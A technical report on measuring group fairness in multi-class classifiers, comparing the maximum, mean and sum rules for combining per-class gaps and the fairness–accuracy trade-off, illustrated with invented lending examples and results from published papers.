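# Combining group-fairness gaps across several classes: the maximum, mean and sum rules and the fairness–accuracy trade-off

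## Classes, groups and the rates behind a fairness score

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one outcome from a fixed list. Banks, hospitals and courts use classifiers to sort people, and the results may differ between men and women or between ethnic groups. Research on group fairness measures these differences. An auditor calculates a rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, for each demographic group and compares the results.

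Most fairness metrics assume a yes-or-no decision, but many decisions with legal weight have more than two possible outcomes. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) mentions credit tiers, triage levels and academic results. With more outcomes, there are several differences between groups to measure, and anyone who wants to compare two models or set a limit has to combine them into one number. The usual choices are the largest difference (the maximum rule), the average (the mean rule) and the total (the sum rule).

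In this report, a *class* is an outcome that the classifier can assign, such as a loan tier, and K is the number of classes. A *group* is a set of people who share a protected attribute, such as sex, or a combination of attributes, such as sex and race, and G is the number of groups. Lawyers also call such a group a "protected class", but "class" here always means an outcome.

### One confusion matrix per group

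Y is a person's true class, Ŷ is the class that the classifier assigns, and S is the person's group. For K classes, a confusion matrix has K rows and K columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the number of cases whose true class is i and whose predicted class is j. The *confusion_matrix* function in the Python library scikit-learn follows this convention, but some other references swap the axes.

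The library's documentation has an example with six animals. The classifier labels both ants correctly, labels the only bird "cat", and labels two of the three cats "cat" and the third "ant". With the classes in the order ant, bird, cat, the rows of the matrix are (2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Dividing each row by its total turns the counts into rates, so the cat row becomes (1/3, 0, 2/3). The diagonal entry, 2/3, is the *recall* for cats, the share of true cats that the classifier gets right.

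In a fairness audit, the auditor builds a separate matrix for each group. *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) and *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) both express their fairness criteria in terms of such matrices. The auditor then uses the matrices to fill in a *class-by-group table*, with one row per class and one column per group. Each cell contains the rate to compare, which depends on the fairness criterion.

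### Three criteria, for two classes and for K

Start with two classes, where Ŷ = 1 is the favourable decision, and two groups a and b.

*Demographic parity* asks for equal rates of favourable decisions:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = b).

*Equal opportunity* asks for the same thing only among people whose true class is favourable:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = b).

*Equalized odds* adds the people whose true class is unfavourable:

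Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The last two come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* by Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016). In their loan example, equal opportunity means that people who would pay a loan back have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. They proposed it partly because a lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. Their criteria also have a weakness, because they treat the recorded outcome Y as correct. The guide *Common fairness metrics*, from the open-source library Fairlearn, warns that historical bias may mean the labels have little value, and suggests demographic parity for data with known biases.

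For K classes the formulas run over every class:

- demographic parity: Pr(Ŷ = k | S = a) = Pr(Ŷ = k | S = b) for every class k;
- equal opportunity: Pr(Ŷ = k | Y = k, S = a) = Pr(Ŷ = k | Y = k, S = b) for every class k;
- equalized odds: Pr(Ŷ = k | Y = j, S = a) = Pr(Ŷ = k | Y = j, S = b) for every true class j and predicted class k.

Demographic parity compares the column totals of the group matrices, each divided by the size of its group. Equal opportunity compares the diagonals of the row-normalized matrices, and equalized odds compares all entries of those matrices.

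Papers disagree on what to call the middle formula. Putzel and Lee call it multiclass equality of opportunity. Grazioso and colleagues call it "Diagonal Equality" because they argue that the original criterion does not carry over to K classes, and they point to an earlier paper that used the same formula for equalized odds. Their objection has merit, because with K = 2 the formula requires equal recall for both true classes, which is equivalent to equalized odds. This report uses "equal opportunity" because it is the more familiar name, but the formula is a safer guide than the name when comparing papers.

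With three or more classes, equal opportunity and equalized odds are no longer equivalent. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, observe that two groups can have the same recall for every class and still suffer very different errors. Suppose that in both groups 70% of the applicants who merit a premium loan get one, but the other 30% get a standard loan in one group and no loan in the other. These applicants show no difference under equal opportunity but two differences of 0.30 under equalized odds, one in the rate of standard loans and one in the rate of refusals. This would matter a good deal in Putzel and Lee's example of forecasting the time until a person reoffends, where predicting three years when the truth is one year is a much worse error than predicting three when the truth is two.

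### How many gaps there are

The rate r(k, a) is the entry in row k and column a of the class-by-group table. A *gap* is the absolute difference between two groups' rates in one row, |r(k, a) − r(k, b)|.

Under demographic parity, each column of the table adds up to 1 because each person receives exactly one class. If one group receives some class more often than another group does, it must therefore receive other classes less often, and the signed differences between the two columns add up to zero. With two classes, the refusal rate is 1 minus the approval rate, so the refusal gap equals the approval gap. Two groups then have only one demographic-parity gap, and no rule is needed to combine gaps. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021) note the same reduction to a single condition when K = 2 in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*.

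A third class breaks this. If group A meets with refusal 20 points more often than group B, the missing 20 points may all come out of one other class, or a few points may come out of each. Each pair of groups now has K gaps that can differ in size. G groups form G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so the table holds

K × G(G − 1)/2

gaps. That is 4 for four classes and two groups, and 40 for four classes and five groups. Equal opportunity has the same count. Equalized odds has K² rates per group, which makes 16 gaps in the first case and 160 in the second.

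With more than two groups, even a two-class problem requires a choice about how to combine the gaps between groups. Fairlearn's function for the demographic-parity difference handles only binary decisions and returns the highest selection rate minus the lowest. In the guide's worked example, three groups have selection rates of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50, and the function returns 0.25. This is the largest of the three pairwise gaps, so anyone who uses the function is taking a maximum over pairs of groups, perhaps without thinking about it.

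### A lender with four outcomes

In this report's running example, which is invented, a lender's classifier gives each applicant one of four outcomes: refusal, a small loan, a standard loan or a premium loan. Applicants belong to group A or group B, and the lender is choosing between two models, P and Q. Group B receives each outcome at a rate of 0.25 under both models. The rates are demographic-parity rates, so they include every applicant in a group, whether or not that applicant would repay.

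| Outcome | Group B, both models | Group A, model P | Gap under P | Group A, model Q | Gap under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Small loan | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Standard loan | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Premium loan | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Either model could be considered the less fair one. Model P has the larger single gaps, and one of them is in refusals, probably the most harmful outcome. P refuses 45 of every 100 applicants from group A, against 25 from group B, but it gives both groups standard and premium loans at the same rates. Model Q refuses slightly fewer people from group A than P does, but it gives a standard or premium loan to only 20 of every 100 applicants from group A, against 50 from group B. Under Q, the two groups' rates differ for every outcome. The three rules also disagree about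 which model is less fair.

The gaps are absolute values, so they don't show the direction of a difference. Under Q, the gap of 0.15 for refusals is an excess for group A, while the gap of 0.15 for premium loans is a shortfall.

### What equal rates can cost in accuracy

A lender also wants its classifier to be accurate, which may conflict with making it fair. The *fairness–accuracy curve* describes how much the two aims conflict. For each *tolerance*, the largest fairness score that one is prepared to accept, it shows the highest accuracy among all classifiers that stay within that tolerance. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) defines the curve for a single demographic-parity gap as a Pareto front. A classifier is on the front if no other classifier does at least as well on both accuracy and fairness and better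 on one.

The curve never falls as the tolerance grows, because any classifier that meets a stricter limit also meets a looser one, and beyond some point it is flat. Denis and colleagues, who take the largest class gap as their score, prove that under a continuity condition, either the most accurate classifier overall is already within the tolerance, so the limit does not reduce accuracy, or the best permitted classifier has a score exactly equal to the tolerance. They add that a sum could replace the maximum.

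A curve in this sense is a property of the data, and trained models usually lie below it. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) report in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* that the trade-off depends sharply on the data distribution, the fairness metric and the tolerance.

Demographic parity rules out perfect accuracy when the groups' repayment rates differ. Suppose that 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay a loan. A classifier that always predicted correctly would approve 60% of one group and 30% of the other, which violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues made this objection in general terms, and Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, derived a lower bound on the resulting error. If the classifier approves the same share q of both groups, it must be wrong about at least |0.60 −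 q| of group A and at least |0.30 − q| of group B. For any q, the two error rates add up to at least 0.30, the difference between the repayment rates, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more.

Overall accuracy can hide a difference in error rates between groups. If nine applicants in ten belong to group A and the rest to group B, a lender who approves 60% of each group could be right about everyone in A and wrong about 30% of B, and still have an overall accuracy of 97%.

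For K classes the corresponding result is in Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*. It concerns classifiers that may use group membership and may randomize. Assume first that the applicant's data determine the true class without error. Let p(k, a) be the share of group a whose true class is k, let w(a) be the group's share of the population, and let q(k) be the common rate at which every group is to receive class k. The lowest possible error rate under exact demographic parity is then the minimum, over all choices of q, of

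Σₐ w(a) × ½ Σₖ |p(k, a) − q(k)|.

The inner half-sum is the share of group a that has to receive a wrong class for its rates to become q.

Take the lender's four outcomes again, with new numbers. The outcomes that applicants merit, from refusal up to premium loan, have shares of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 in group A and 0.25 each in group B, and the groups are of equal size. A perfect classifier has gaps of 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. To remove them, the lender could give a worse outcome than they merit to 20% of group A, which is 10% of all applicants, and no other choice of q does better. If the lender only requires every gap to stay below some limit, the same reasoning gives the whole curve:

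| Largest gap allowed | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.15 or more | 100% |
| 0.10 | 97.5% |
| 0.05 | 95% |
| 0 | 90% |

Between 0.15 and 0.05, only the refusal and premium gaps have to shrink. Below 0.05, all four gaps have to shrink, and each further cut lowers accuracy by twice as much.

Real outcomes are noisier than this. Two applicants with identical files may behave differently, so even the best classifier makes mistakes, and the curve levels off somewhere below 100%. Xian and colleagues show that when groups have the same true outcomes, parity doesn't reduce accuracy if there is no noise, but it can if there is. Suppose 60% of each group would repay. In group A every applicant looks the same, with a 60% chance of repaying, so the most accurate policy is to approve them all. In group B the files show exactly who will repay, so the most accurate policy is to approve only that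 60%. The approval rates then differ by 0.40, even though the repayment rates are identical. If the groups are the same size, the most accurate way to close this gap is to refuse 40% of group A at random, which lowers overall accuracy by 4 percentage points.

A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity, whatever the groups' true outcomes, because its recall is 1 for every class in every group. These criteria reduce accuracy when the classifier makes more mistakes in one group than in another. In the example just given, the lender can tell good risks from bad in group B but not in group A. Under equalized odds, it would have to treat group B as if its files were equally uninformative, at least until it finds better data on group A. Hardt and colleagues consider this pressure to collect better data an advantage of their criterion.

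## Choosing which gaps to count

Two auditors who both report the largest gap for the same classifier can still get different numbers. One may compare selection rates while the other compares error rates. They may also disagree about which groups to compare, whether to subtract or divide the rates, and whether to include every class. These decisions come before the choice between the maximum, the mean and the sum, and they alone can reverse the ranking of two models.

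### Which rates to compare

Demographic parity and equal opportunity each use K rates per group. For equalized odds, Putzel and Lee define two versions. Their *term-by-term* version is the formula for K classes given earlier, which compares all K² cells of the row-normalized confusion matrix. Their *classwise* version compares only 2K rates. It asks for equal recall for every class, and also for an equal rate of wrongly receiving each class:

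Pr(Ŷ = k | Y ≠ k, S = a).

This rate pools everyone in the group whose true class is not k. (Putzel and Lee write the condition as Ŷ ≠ Y in their main text, but in their appendix they derive the constraint from the form shown here.) With ten classes, the term-by-term version compares 100 rates per group, and the classwise version compares 20.

Merging allows one error gap to cancel another, which Putzel and Lee describe as a trade between cells. Suppose a lender has three outcomes, and one third of each group merits each outcome. The cells show the share of applicants who receive each decision:

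| Applicant merits | Group | Refusal | Standard loan | Premium loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Refusal | B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Standard loan | A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Standard loan | B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Premium loan | A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Premium loan | B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Among applicants who merit a premium loan, the lender refuses 20% in group A and 10% in group B. Among those who merit a standard loan, the rates are reversed. Both groups therefore have the same merged rate of wrongful refusal, 0.15. The groups also match on the other two classes, so all six classwise gaps are zero. The selection rates are equal too, at one third each. Only the term-by-term version shows the difference, with six gaps of 0.10.

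A classifier can satisfy the term-by-term version and still fail the classwise one, because the merged rate also depends on each group's mix of true classes. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 20% of those who merit a standard loan and 5% of those who merit a premium loan, in both groups. If standard cases make up 80% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 20% in group B, the merged rates are 0.17 and 0.08. The classwise gap is then 0.09, although the refusal rate for each true class is the same in both groups. When the groups have the same mix of true classes, any classifier that satisfies the term-by-term version also satisfies the classwise one.

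It is unclear from Putzel and Lee's experiments which version lowers accuracy more. On synthetic data with three groups and the same class mix in each, the relative loss of accuracy was about 8 percentage points smaller under the term-by-term version. This is surprising because the term-by-term version is stricter, so the best accuracy it allows can't be higher. Part of the explanation may be that half of the runs maximized average recall instead of accuracy. With two groups, there was no clear difference between the versions.

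The better argument for the full matrix is that some errors do more harm than others. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, choose it because it matters to a patient which wrong diagnosis they get. Putzel and Lee think equal recall may be enough when every outcome is good, as when a college decides which admitted students also get a scholarship or a place in an honours programme. This does not apply to lending when applicants can be refused.

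Grazioso and colleagues sort these and several other metrics under four headings: independence, separation, sufficiency and accuracy. *Independence* means that predictions are unrelated to group. *Separation* means that predictions are unrelated to group among people with the same true class. *Sufficiency* means that the true class is unrelated to group among people with the same prediction.

| Heading | Metric | Rate to compare | Rates per group |
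|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Demographic parity | Share who receive class k | K |
| Independence | Conditional demographic parity | The same share within each stratum, such as an income bracket | K × number of strata |
| Separation | Equalized odds, term-by-term | Share of true class j who receive class k | K² |
| Separation | Diagonal equality ("equal opportunity" in this report) | Share of true class k who receive class k | K |
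| Separation | Off-diagonal equality | Share of true class j who receive a different class k | K² − K |
| Sufficiency | Predictive parity | Share of those who receive class k whose true class is k | K |
| Accuracy | Equal accuracy | Share of correct predictions | 1 |

Equal accuracy compares groups on a single overall figure, so there are no gaps to combine across classes, but it also omits the most information about errors. In one example, a hospital triage system classifies 85% of patients correctly in every group. In one group, all the mistakes send routine patients to urgent care, while in another, they all classify emergencies as routine.

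Grazioso and colleagues also prove that if all the off-diagonal rates are equal across groups, the diagonal rates must be equal too, because each row of the matrix adds up to 1. The two conditions are therefore equivalent when the gaps are zero, but the scores can differ when they are not. Suppose group A's rates for two kinds of error on the same class are each 0.10 higher than group B's, so its recall for that class is 0.20 lower. The largest gap is then 0.20 if the auditor includes the diagonal and 0.10 otherwise.

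An auditor usually can't require a classifier to meet every criterion in the table at once. With two classes and repayment rates that differ between groups, demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the predictions are unrelated to the true class. Grazioso and colleagues prove that there are exceptions with three or more classes, though they expect them to be very rare in practice. For instance, two groups may contain the same share of people who merit refusal but different shares who merit standard and premium loans. A classifier can satisfy both criteria if it can't tell standard and premium borrowers apart and so gives both the same mix of outcomes.

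Many classifiers produce a probability for each class before they assign one, so the auditor has to decide whether to compare groups by these probabilities or by the assigned classes. *A Reduction to Binary Approach for Debiasing Multiclass Datasets* (Alabdulmohsin, Schrouff and Koyejo, 2022) defines multi-class demographic parity with the average probability score for each class. Suppose a two-class model gives every member of group A a score of 0.51 for approval and every member of group B a score of 0.49. The average scores differ by only 0.02, but a lender that approves everyone above 0.50 will approve all of group A and none of group B, so the approval rates differ by 1. Putzel and Lee warn of the same problem with their own method, which produces fair probabilities but guarantees fair decisions only if the user draws each person's class at random from those probabilities, rather than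 always picking the most likely class. A fairness measure for real decisions should therefore use the classes that people receive.

### Which groups to compare

Suppose group A makes up 80% of applicants and groups B and C 10% each, and their rates of premium loans are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20. The overall rate is 0.30. There are at least three ways to turn this row of the table into a number:

- Compare every pair of groups, as Grazioso and colleagues do. The largest gap is 0.20, between B and C.
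- Compare each group with the overall rate, as Zhang and colleagues do for all three criteria and Dentcheva and Tian do for equalized odds. The largest difference is 0.10.
- Compare each group with everyone outside it, as in *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (2023). The largest difference is 0.11.

Simple algebra connects the three. Let w(a) be group a's share of the population. The overall rate is a weighted average of the group's own rate and the rate among everyone else, so

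(group's rate − overall rate) = (1 − w(a)) × (group's rate − everyone else's rate).

For a small group, the two differences are nearly the same. For a large group, the difference from the overall rate is much smaller, because the group makes up most of the average. The overall rate lies between the lowest and highest group rates, so the largest pairwise gap is at least as large as the largest difference from the overall rate, and at most twice as large. A tolerance of 0.05 in Zhang and colleagues' constraint therefore allows two groups to differ by as much as 0.10.

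A comparison with the overall rate also depends on each group's share of applicants. If two groups of equal size have rates of 0.40 and 0.20, each is 0.10 away from the average. If the first group grows to 90% of applicants, the average rises to 0.38 and the second group is now 0.18 below it, even though the lender treats both groups as before. The pairwise gap remains 0.20, which is a good reason to compare pairs in an audit that will be repeated over several years.

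Comparing each group with the overall rate requires fewer training constraints than comparing every pair of groups. With five groups, each class needs five comparisons instead of ten. A developer who wants to guarantee that pairwise gaps stay within a certain limit can keep each group within half that limit of the overall rate, although this may be stricter than necessary.

*Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* limits the signed difference, so it restricts how far a group's rate may be above everyone else's but not how far below. With two groups this makes no difference, because one group's shortfall is the other's excess, but with more groups it can. If a small group never receives a premium loan while everyone else receives one at a rate of 0.30, the shortfall does not count. The group must receive other outcomes more often to make up for it, but with four classes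 the excess could be as small as 0.10 in each of the other three. Limiting the absolute difference instead would count the shortfall.

### Subtracting or dividing

An auditor can also divide one group's rate by another's. For two groups, the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) lists the difference in positive rates, their ratio, and the "p-rule", the smaller of the two possible ratios. The best-known threshold for a ratio is the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, which requires one group's pass rate to be more than 80% of the other's. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) extends the ratio to any number of groups by dividing the lowest rate by the highest.

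The two forms can disagree about which class is the problem, especially if one class is rare. In this invented example, only a few applicants receive a premium loan:

| Outcome | Group A | Group B | Difference | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Small loan | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Standard loan | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Premium loan | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

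Refusals are the worst class by difference, and premium loans are third. Premium loans are by far the worst by ratio, and they are the only class with a ratio below four fifths. Both rankings are correct, since group A would need premium loans for two more people in every hundred to match group B, and a member of group B is three times as likely to get one.

Sabato and colleagues object to both differences and ratios. When a class is very rare, all reasonable classifiers have differences close to zero, so the difference carries little information. Ratios can become arbitrarily large when one of the rates is very small. They instead propose measuring the smallest share of the population that the classifier must be treating differently from some common baseline. This measure is easier to interpret than a sum of gaps, and they present it as meaningful even for rare diseases. However, their formula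 weights each true class by its share of the population, so unequal treatment of patients with a disease that affects 1% of people can add at most 0.01.

*Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) divides each group's rate by the overall rate and requires the result to be within α of 1. This ratio is less extreme than one group's rate divided by another's, because the overall rate is zero only if nobody receives the class. Multiplying the condition by the overall rate turns it into a limit on differences, equal to α times the overall rate for each class. If the groups in the table are the same size, the overall rates are 0.43 for refusals and 0.02 for premium loans. Setting α to 0.20 allows a group's rate to differ from the overall rate by 0.086 for refusals but only 0.004 for premium loans. Using ratios is therefore much like using differences with a heavy weight on rare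 classes.

Ratios also depend on whether the auditor compares the chances of getting an outcome or of not getting it. Group A's chance of getting a premium loan is one third of group B's, but their chances of not getting one are nearly equal, at 0.99 and 0.97. The difference is 0.02 either way. Even a lender who only approves or refuses loans has two different ratios to report, one for approvals and one for refusals.

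The survey notes that the computer scientist Žliobaitė advised against ratios because they are harder to interpret. Differences are also better for a score that combines classes, because they all have the same unit, people per hundred, so their total or average has a clear meaning. A total of ratios has no clear meaning, and one rare class can dominate it. If a rare class is especially important, it is more transparent to report its ratio separately or give it an explicit weight.

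### Leaving some classes out

Fairness constraints don't have to cover every class. In *Learning Optimal Fair Scoring Systems for Multi-Class Classification*, Rouzot, Ferry and Huguet (2022) let the user choose a set of *sensitive labels*, the classes with a great impact on people's lives. They apply the fairness constraints only to those classes because unnecessary constraints can lower performance. Their classifier has one short points table for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. An optimization program chooses the points.

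The experiments constrain only the "medium" quality class in a wine dataset and all four categories in a customer dataset. They show that the method can trade accuracy against fairness. The trade-off curves use one fixed set of sensitive labels for each dataset, so they don't measure how much accuracy a smaller set would preserve.

In the running example, which model is less fair depends on which classes count. If only refusals count, model P has a gap of 0.20 and model Q has a gap of 0.15. If only premium loans count, P has no gap and Q's is still 0.15.

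Under demographic parity, constraining only some classes can also shift the gap to the others. Model Q refuses 40% of group A and 25% of group B. If the lender had to equalize only refusals, it could move 15 of every 100 group A applicants from refusal to a small loan. The refusal gap would disappear, but the gap in small loans would double from 0.15 to 0.30, and group A would still receive far fewer standard and premium loans. This may be acceptable, since those 15 applicants are better off, but the lender should publish the gaps for the classes it left out.

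Leaving out one class has no effect if the lender wants exact demographic parity. Each group's prediction rates add up to 1, so if K − 1 of them match across groups, the last one must match too. If the lender allows a gap of up to 0.05 in three of its four classes, the gap in the fourth can be at most 0.15. Equal opportunity instead compares recall, and a classifier's recall for premium loans does not follow from its recall for the other classes, so leaving out even one class means the gap in that class is not limited.

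Rouzot and colleagues define equal opportunity as a comparison of recall, but the constraint they print divides by the size of the whole group instead of the number of people in it whose true class is k. Anyone reusing their program should check this. Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of another qualify for a premium loan, and the classifier correctly identifies half of them in each group. The recall gap is zero, but the printed constraint would compare 0.20 with 0.10.

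### Checking one class against the rest

Many auditors avoid multi-class metrics by using *one-vs-rest*, in which they treat one class as positive, merge the others, and apply an ordinary two-class metric. Dentcheva and Tian call this a standard approach, in which the auditor repeats the step for every class and then combines the results.

Grazioso and colleagues tested what happens when an auditor relies on a single class instead. They used Adult, a dataset of US census records that normally has two classes, income above or below $50,000. They split the lower-income class by education to make three classes of 39%, 36% and 25% of the records, and removed the education columns from the input. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and calculated each metric in three ways:

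- They trained on three classes and took the largest gap over all of them.
- They trained on three classes but merged two of them when measuring fairness.
- They merged two classes before training, so that each comparison had its own two-class model.

They repeated this over ten splits of the data and averaged the scores. The table gives the results by sex for the three-class model:

| Positive class | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
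|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, less education | 0.0487 | 0.0914 | 0.0375 |
| Low income, more education | 0.3228 | 0.3342 | 0.0462 |
| High income | 0.2741 | 0.1778 | 0.0388 |
| **Multi-class score** | **0.3228** | **0.3342** | **0.0650** |

An auditor who looked only at the class with low income and less education would report a demographic-parity gap of about 0.05, even though another class has a gap of 0.32. Grazioso and colleagues conclude from results like this that one-vs-rest is unreliable for auditing.

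That conclusion is too broad for demographic parity. Merging the other classes does not change the rate at which a group receives class k, so each one-vs-rest gap is one row of the class-by-group table. The multi-class score of 0.3228 is the largest of the three gaps. An auditor who checks every class and keeps the largest gap therefore gets the same answer as one who uses the multi-class metric, but an auditor who checks only one class can miss it. The three gaps also illustrate the zero-sum rule for demographic parity, since the two smaller ones, 0.0487 and 0.2741, add up to 0.3228.

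The class with the largest gap can also differ between sex and race, so it would be a mistake to choose the class once and reuse it. When Grazioso and colleagues compared white and non-white people using the same model, the largest gap was 0.1455, in the high-income class. The class with the largest gap by sex had a gap of only 0.0431 by race.

The separately trained two-class models had demographic-parity gaps by sex of 0.0236, 0.3449 and 0.2611. These gaps come from the decisions of different classifiers, so they are not evidence of how well one-vs-rest measures the three-class model's fairness.

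Some of the reported shortfall comes from the averaging. Predictive parity depends only on the share of people assigned to class k who truly belong to it, and merging the other classes can't change that share. Yet the largest one-vs-rest value is 0.0462, while the multi-class score is 0.0650. If the code follows the published definitions, the difference must come from the order of the calculation. The multi-class score takes the largest gap in each of the ten splits and then averages those gaps, while the one-vs-rest figures average each class's gap over the splits before the largest is picked. The multi-class score is therefore higher if different classes have the largest gap in different splits.

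Merging classes can also make a gap look larger. The equal-accuracy gap between men and women was 0.0368 for the three-class model but 0.1248 with the two low-income classes merged. After the merge, confusing those two classes no longer counted as an error, and the remaining errors were less evenly spread between men and women.

Merging several classes on both sides, as a bank might when it separates "good" from "bad" outcomes, is riskier still. If the lender in the running example counts refusals and small loans as bad, model P gives a bad outcome to 50% of each group, so its largest gap falls from 0.20 over the four separate classes to zero. Model Q gives a bad outcome to 80% of group A and 50% of group B, so its largest gap doubles from 0.15 to 0.30.

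For equalized odds, one-vs-rest loses information even if the auditor checks every class, because it doesn't record which wrong class people received. Each comparison keeps only the recall for class k and the merged rate of wrongly receiving it. Across all K classes, these are the 2K rates of Putzel and Lee's classwise version, as Rouzot and colleagues also point out. In the three-class lending example, all three one-vs-rest audits would show perfect equalized odds, although the lender refuses premium-worthy applicants in group A twice as often as those in group B.

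The loss does not appear in the Adult results by sex, where the highest one-vs-rest value equals the multi-class score. The largest gap there is probably in recall, which one-vs-rest preserves. By race, the highest one-vs-rest value was 0.1016, below the multi-class score of 0.1192, and the shortfall was larger on the student-dropout data. The published averages don't show how much of the shortfall comes from merged errors and how much from the order of averaging. To separate the two, an auditor would need to take the maximum in the same way for both methods or print the full matrix for each group.

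## Computing the maximum, the mean and the sum

After choosing the rates and the groups, an auditor has a complete class-by-group table and must reduce it to one number. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, do this in two steps. They first combine the groups within each class into one number per class, then combine those numbers across the classes. Han and colleagues study language-processing systems and argue that earlier work did little to spell out the assumptions behind either step.

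### From a table to a score

Han and colleagues collected nine versions of the first step from earlier papers. The table below applies seven of them to the premium-loan example, where the three groups have rates of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20, with an unweighted average of 0.30.

| Way of combining the groups | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest rate minus lowest rate | 0.20 |
| Largest distance from the average | 0.10 |
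| Average distance from the average | 0.067 |
| Variance | 0.010 |
| Lowest rate | 0.20 |
| Lowest rate ÷ average | 0.67 |
| Highest rate ÷ lowest rate | 2.00 |

The figure 0.20 appears twice by coincidence. The first line gives a difference, which is fairer when smaller, while the fifth gives a rate, and a higher rate means the worst-off group does better.

The calculations below use the first line of the table, the largest pairwise gap in class k, and write it g(k).

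For the second step, Han and colleagues list the mean, the root-mean-square (the square root of the average squared gap) and, in two-class problems, the positive class alone. Their list omits the maximum over classes, although Denis and colleagues and Grazioso and colleagues use it. So do Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, who add that a mean or a sum could replace it. The three rules are:

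- maximum: maxₖ g(k);
- sum: Σₖ g(k);
- mean: (1/K) Σₖ g(k).

Two of them belong to one family, which Han and colleagues use to organize the whole subject. The *generalized mean* with power p is

M(p) = ((1/K) Σₖ g(k)^p)^(1/p).

The power mean of the gaps, with exponent p, equals their ordinary mean when p = 1 and their root-mean-square when p = 2. It approaches the largest gap as p grows without limit. Raising p gives more weight to large gaps and never lowers the score, so for any model the mean is at most the root-mean-square, which is at most the maximum.

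Han and colleagues also give a version with a weight for each class, but their formula mistakenly divides by the number of classes even though the weights must already add up to 1. With four equally weighted classes and p = 1, it would return a quarter of the mean. Removing this division corrects the formula.

The sum is not a generalized mean, because it doesn't divide by K. It belongs to a closely related family, the L_q norms:

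(Σₖ g(k)^q)^(1/q).

Here q = 1 gives the sum, and a very large q again gives the maximum. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) uses these norms to combine gaps between groups, but the arithmetic is the same for classes. For the same power, the norm is K^(1/q) times the generalized mean, so both rank models identically when K is fixed.

### Scores for the two loan models

In the running example, model P has two gaps of 0.20 and two of zero, and model Q has four gaps of 0.15.

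| Rule | Model P | Model Q | Less fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.15 | P |
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.60 | Q |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.15 | Q |
| Root-mean-square | 0.141 | 0.150 | Q |

Given the same applicants and decisions, a lender who wants the lower maximum would choose Q, and one who wants the lower mean or sum would choose P.

Under the generalized mean, the ranking of P and Q depends on the exponent p. Half of P's gaps are 0.20 and half are zero, so P's score is 0.20 × (1/2)^(1/p). Q's score is 0.15 for every p. The scores are equal at p ≈ 2.4, and the ranking reverses there. The root-mean-square (p = 2) is just below that point, so it ranks P and Q in the same order as the mean.

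Other rules can favor either model or neither. Monnier and colleagues describe *ordered weighted averaging*, which sorts the gaps by size and weights them by rank. If a lender gives half the weight to the largest gap and spreads the other half evenly over all four, both models score 0.15. Another of their rules is the share of gaps above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.10, that is half of P's gaps and all of Q's, which favors P. At 0.18, it is half of P's and none of Q's, which favors Q.

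### What half the sum measures

Under demographic parity with two groups, half the sum is the smallest share of one group whose outcomes would have to change for its rates to match the other group's.

Under model Q, group A has 15 more refusals and 15 more small loans per 100 members than group B, and 15 fewer standard loans and 15 fewer premium loans. At least 30 of every 100 group A members must therefore move out of the first two classes to match group B's rates, and 30 is enough because the other two classes are short by the same number. That share, 0.30, is half of Q's sum of 0.60. Under model P, the lender could match the rates by moving 20 of every 100 group A applicants from refusal to a small loan, and that share, 0.20, is half of P's sum.

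The argument works for any number of classes. Each group's rates add up to 1, so one group's total surplus over the other equals its total shortfall. The sum of the absolute gaps includes every necessary change twice, once in the class a person leaves and once in the class they enter. Halving the sum gives the number of people who must change class. Xian and colleagues' formula for the accuracy lost under exact parity contains the same half-sum.

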